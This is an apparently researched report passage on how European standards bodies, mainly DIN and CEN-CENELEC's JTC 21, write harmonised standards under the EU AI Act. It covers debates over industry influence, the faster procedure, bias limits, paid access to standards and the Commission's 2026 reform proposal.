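Bitkom's complaint is also awkward for DIN, which argues that standards reduce regulation because the users fill in the details themselves. If users find the result too detailed, the reason is probably partly who wrote it and partly the law. Large companies can spare more experts for the committees than small ones can, and the Commission won't cite a standard that leaves out what the Act requires.

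ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards, including one on risk, jointly with ISO and IEC. A company that sells in Europe, Japan and the United States may therefore have to follow two sets of procedures. But the example of ISO/IEC 42001 shows why JTC 21 might accept this duplication. If it had adopted an international text that did not fit the Act, the Commission could have refused to cite it, and European companies would have had no presumption of conformity.

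JTC 21 still accepted some international work. According to Smith, another draft, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, was about to go to a ballot as a joint European and international standard when EN 18286 reached enquiry.

Gabler's point that European standards fit existing law is also a fair reply to this complaint, though it doesn't help a company that needs the standard now.

### Does the faster procedure weaken consensus?

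Some members of JTC 21 objected to the emergency measures of October 2025, arguing that the faster procedure weakens the consensus that is supposed to distinguish a standard from a document written by a few experts.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. The boards also decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry went well, in which case JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

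CEN and CENELEC call this "an exceptional and temporary measure". They add that they consulted the associations representing groups such as consumers and workers, that the working groups still see each draft, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

This addresses concerns about access better than concerns about influence. An expert who finds a serious flaw during the enquiry can expect the committee to deal with it before publication under the normal procedure, but under the faster one the committee may publish the standard first and fix the flaw later. If the Commission cites the first version, providers can rely on the flawed text in the meantime. The Commission's review might catch a conflict with the Act, but is less likely to catch a poor test method that is compatible with the law.

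EN 18286 appears to have gone through a formal vote after all, so it is not a good test of these fears. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, was also satisfied with its part in the work. It writes in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that its experts contributed from the beginning and pushed for clear requirements to protect consumers. The six delayed drafts will show more about how the small group uses its position.

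Winterhalter does not appear to have commented publicly on the faster procedure or on Bitkom's complaints. He sat on CEN's administrative board when the technical boards made their decision. The decision is hard to reconcile with his description of DIN as the orchestrator of a balanced dialogue, because it gives a few people more say over the text. He might answer that if a standard is late, nobody gets a balanced dialogue about the law companies face, but he hasn't made that argument in public.

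### What the standards do not cover

All ten subjects in the request concern high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. If the recruitment company builds its software on another firm's language model, EN 18286 helps the company with its own duties, which differ from those of the firm that trained the model.

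The Commission's AI Office has been enforcing these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

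Article 40 allows harmonised standards here too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Instead, the Commission refers developers to a voluntary code of practice. The code offers practical guidance, much as a standard would, but following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

The European standards therefore cover only part of AI safety. They deal with how a company builds and checks a system for a particular use, which is close to the industrial engineering that Winterhalter knows. The dangers that a very capable model might pose across many uses, including the loss of human control, fall under rules for which nobody has yet requested a standard.

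## Should standards bodies settle the details of AI law?

Once the Commission cites a standard for high-risk systems, a text written by a private committee helps decide whether a company has obeyed the law. Critics object to who sits on these committees, what kind of question they settle, how much the standards cost to read and how little control public authorities have over them. Winterhalter's main public answer is DIN's *The ruling of the European Court of Justice strengthens the proven division* (2024), a statement he signed with Wolfgang Niedziella of DKE on a case about toy standards. Most of the defence of this arrangement comes from DIN, CEN and CENELEC, or the Commission.

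### Do companies dominate the committees?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, tried to find out who writes the AI standards. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one. The group therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added others from colleagues' posts and conference profiles. It found 143 people, according to its *Bias baked in* (2025).

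| Represents | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55 per cent. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones, including four current employees each of Microsoft and IBM.

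The count doesn't prove that business has a majority. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the business share could be from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on how many of the 57 uncounted experts worked for business. The group sees no reason to suspect bias in self-reported information, but a consultant has more to gain than a civil servant from advertising committee work on LinkedIn.

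The European Commission later gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. In January 2025, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Both counts could be accurate, but outsiders can't check how many experts answered the questionnaire or whether a self-employed consultant counted as independent, because the results are on an internal platform.

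Companies also gain influence in some ways that a headcount doesn't show. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions at a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer of a national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. Someone from a non-profit organisation said it took nine months to get access to the documents. At a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, the trade union adviser Guido De Jongh called membership fees a barrier for non-commercial groups, according to the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026).

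DIN replies that the process is open. Winterhalter signed a statement saying that experts from industry, research, the public sector and civil society contribute to it. DIN has a Consumer Council, and trade unions and occupational safety experts can take seats on its committees. A single group can also use the block vote to stop a German decision, though not a European one.

At the European level, the Commission funds four organisations that represent weaker interests. On average, it gives Small Business Standards 1.65 million euros a year, the consumer body ANEC 1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS 833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC 366,000. These sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. The four have no vote, but Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

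The weaker groups do take part, and sometimes hold important posts, but they can't match a company that argues its case in several national committees at once. Large companies don't always win, though. An expert who sits on both JTC 21 and SC 42 told Corporate Europe Observatory that big American technology firms pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 as the Act's quality management standard. JTC 21 wrote its own instead, although the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

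The secrecy is harder to defend. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* describes an inquiry opened after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The campaigners want the Commission to publish the experts' employers and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients. The European Commission's earlier *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had called transparency a key principle of standardisation and cited the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. But under that code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal who else took part or whom they work for. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

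The Commission rejects holding standards bodies to the stricter rules it applies to its own expert groups, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a good reason to let these companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding which ones do. DIN's claim of balance would be more convincing if outsiders could check it.

### Can engineers decide how much bias is acceptable?

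Even a perfectly balanced committee might be the wrong body to decide some questions. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for possible bias and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. *Standardised bias?*, a commentary on Article 10, points out that the article leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies.

Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply for jobs through the recruitment software, and 20 of the older and 40 of the younger applicants are suitable. A system that makes no mistakes selects 20 per cent of the older group and 40 per cent of the younger. If the standard requires equal selection rates and the employer still wants 60 people, the system has to select 30 from each group, accepting 10 unsuitable older applicants and rejecting 10 suitable younger ones. If the standard requires equal error rates instead, the system can keep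 selecting 20 and 40 per cent. Engineers can calculate the consequences of either rule, but the choice between them depends on what people think employers owe to applicants. The label "suitable" may also come from past decisions that were unfair to older people.

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, distinguish this kind of question from ordinary product standards. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the present system works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety. Yeung and Shaw argue that for the AI Act it lacks adequate public scrutiny, accountability and opportunities to participate.

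The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) argues, somewhat differently, that legislators expect the standards to clarify the Act, but that neither is likely to answer the Act's hard legal and political questions. In that case, neither the committee nor anyone else decides how much bias is acceptable. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, had the same worry about prescribed steps against bias.

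DIN's answer is that the law sets the goals and standards describe how to reach them. Winterhalter's 2019 remark that standardisation doesn't decide what is ethical fits this view. The Commission then checks the standards. It told the Ombudsman that officials use a checklist, which requires a standard to agree with EU law, avoid interpreting legal requirements, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried this checklist on all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

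These safeguards protect against a standard that contradicts the Act, but they work less well where the Act gives the Commission little to compare a standard with. If a draft allows a gap of ten percentage points between groups, Article 10 gives no number to check it against. The Commission also writes that it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the legal aims. The checklist's requirements seem to conflict here, because a test with no room for arbitrary choices needs a limit, and choosing the limit means interpreting the law.

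The division of labour works for machine guards, because nearly everyone agrees that a guard must keep hands away from the blade. For bias, it works only if someone with political authority has chosen a precise enough goal. A standard could still require providers to use common methods to measure several kinds of bias and to publish the results, which would help courts and regulators without deciding for them.

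Natalia Giorgi of ETUC conceded to Corporate Europe Observatory that legislation would become even more complex if it had to set out all the technical details, but she does not want private organisations to make decisions about fundamental rights.

### Should harmonised standards be free to read?

A rejected applicant who wants to know whether the software followed the rules may need to read the standard. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards on toys, including chemistry sets. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal.

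The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Europäische harmonisierte technische Normen über die Sicherheit von Spielzeug müssen für Unionsbürger* (2024) explains the Court's reasoning on public access to harmonised standards. People in the EU have a right to see documents that the Commission holds, but the Commission may refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest. Harmonised standards are part of EU law because following them brings a presumption of conformity, and the rule of law requires that citizens have free access to the law. Citizens may also need a standard to check whether a product meets legal requirements. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

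Morrison Foerster, one of the law firms on the winning side, called the result a "full reset" of European standardisation. DIN saw much less change. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), published on the day of the ruling, DIN stressed that the Court had not followed the advocate general's proposal to deny copyright to harmonised standards in general.

The statement Winterhalter and Niedziella signed eight days later goes further. They wrote that the phrase "part of EU law" must be read with restrictions, because private organisations write the standards and firms apply them voluntarily. A harmonised standard is therefore not equivalent to a directive or regulation. In their view, the ruling "strengthens the proven division of labour" between the Commission and private standardisation.

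They have a point about copyright, and a standard does differ from a directive. But it is hard to see what the ruling strengthened. The Court based public access on the legal effects of standards, which make them more than private documents. They also give little reason in their statement why citizens should have to pay to read standards.

The main reason is that DIN depends on income from these sales. According to KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, DIN lets people read 446 harmonised standards online for free, out of 3,614 in Europe in early 2026. People must still pay to download or print them. Marion Winkenbach, who runs DIN's publishing arm, said the ruling had not yet hurt it financially, partly because the European institutes interpret it narrowly.

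Reading on a screen is probably enough for a job applicant with one question, but it is less useful to a small firm whose engineers need to work through the text and annotate it.

DIN could still serve its purpose without this income. Slovenia has started using taxes to pay for access to harmonised standards, while the British and French institutes earn most of their money from services such as certification and training. DIN refuses to enter certification because it wants to remain a neutral moderator. Instead, it is trying sponsorship by ministries and industry associations, and an AI assistant that answers questions about standards. Sponsorship would make the texts free, but a trade association that pays for a standard may expect some influence over it.

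The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. By this reasoning, the right of access has applied to EN 18286 since October 2026. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but has no right to see how the committee arrived at it. Free access to the final text therefore does little to answer the complaint about secrecy.

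### Should public authorities write the rules instead?

According to the EESC, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum told the March 2026 hearing that the EU should not outsource harmonised standards at all. He said an accountable body with balanced representation should write them, and named the US Access Board and Accessibility Standards Canada as models.

EU legislators have so far taken smaller steps. The Commission's Standardisation Strategy of February 2022, which Winterhalter and Niedziella quote with approval, treated standards as a matter of technological sovereignty. *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (EUbusiness, 2022) reports that the EU institutions agreed in October 2022 to amend the 2012 regulation on standardisation. The amendment reserved the main decisions on requested standards for national bodies such as DIN.

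One worry at the time was foreign companies' influence in ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, where companies can take part directly. The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

But the amendment did little to give elected politicians more say, because national bodies are not public authorities and companies are well represented on them too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French AI committee and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Only 2 of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society.

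Common specifications would change more, because Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules if suitable standards are missing, and a provider who follows those rules also gets a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, despite the delays, it had no plans to adopt any for the time being. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate. Similarly, as of 2020, the German government had never used its contractual right to replace a late DIN standard.

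The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* warns that wider use of this power could fragment the rules and leaves a copyright problem unsolved.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a standardisation regulation to replace the one from 2012. It would set clearer deadlines for requested standards, define common specifications as a fallback and make standards bodies do more to include small firms and civil society, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. The proposal would also put standards written under EU law in free repositories. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that a new Expert Centre would provide "strategic steering".

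Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission vice-president who presented the plan, said that "those who set the standards shape the technologies, products and markets of tomorrow". Winterhalter has been saying much the same since 2019, but he used the argument to persuade companies to join committees, while Séjourné uses it to justify more coordination by the EU.

Parts of the proposal would reduce the established bodies' role without increasing public control. Other standards organisations could contribute to urgent or highly specialised work, and companies could use interim documents to support conformity before the full standard is ready. Both changes would help a provider waiting for the risk management standard, but they could leave consumers and unions less time to object.

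Three associations of small businesses raise related concerns in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). They fear fragmentation if the EU relies too readily on common specifications and newly designated bodies, and they don't want free access to reduce the funding for their experts. They welcome the chance to get a presumption of conformity sooner. Ola Adach of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, is more enthusiastic in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), where she expects open-source communities to benefit significantly.

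CEN and CENELEC had stated their position in January 2026, the month Winterhalter returned as CEN's Vice-President Policy. The Commission was planning the reform as part of the European Product Act, which also revises the New Legislative Framework and market surveillance. In their paper *European Product Act*, CEN and CENELEC asked the EU to preserve the Commission's partnership with the standards bodies and to keep harmonised standards as the "preferred tool" for technical detail. They also wanted a separate law on standardisation, which the Commission has now proposed. Winterhalter does not appear to have commented publicly on the October proposal.

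The main argument for keeping the partnership is expertise. A dozen officials can find faults in a set of drafts, but writing them takes people who have built and tested AI systems, many of whom work for companies. A public body would have to consult these people too, and it would not be free of industry influence either. Corporate Europe Observatory says that heavy lobbying by industry weakened the AI Act itself, which elected politicians negotiated through the usual legislative process.

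But a public body would have to answer for its choices, which matters most for questions such as the permitted gap between older and younger applicants. The Commission could set a few such limits through common specifications and leave the test methods to JTC 21. Choosing a limit takes little engineering knowledge, so CEN and CENELEC could hardly object that the Commission lacks the expertise. The new regulation may come too late to help with the first AI standards, since Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate it and the rules for recruitment systems apply from December 2027. But Article 41 of the AI Act, which provides for common specifications, is already in force.
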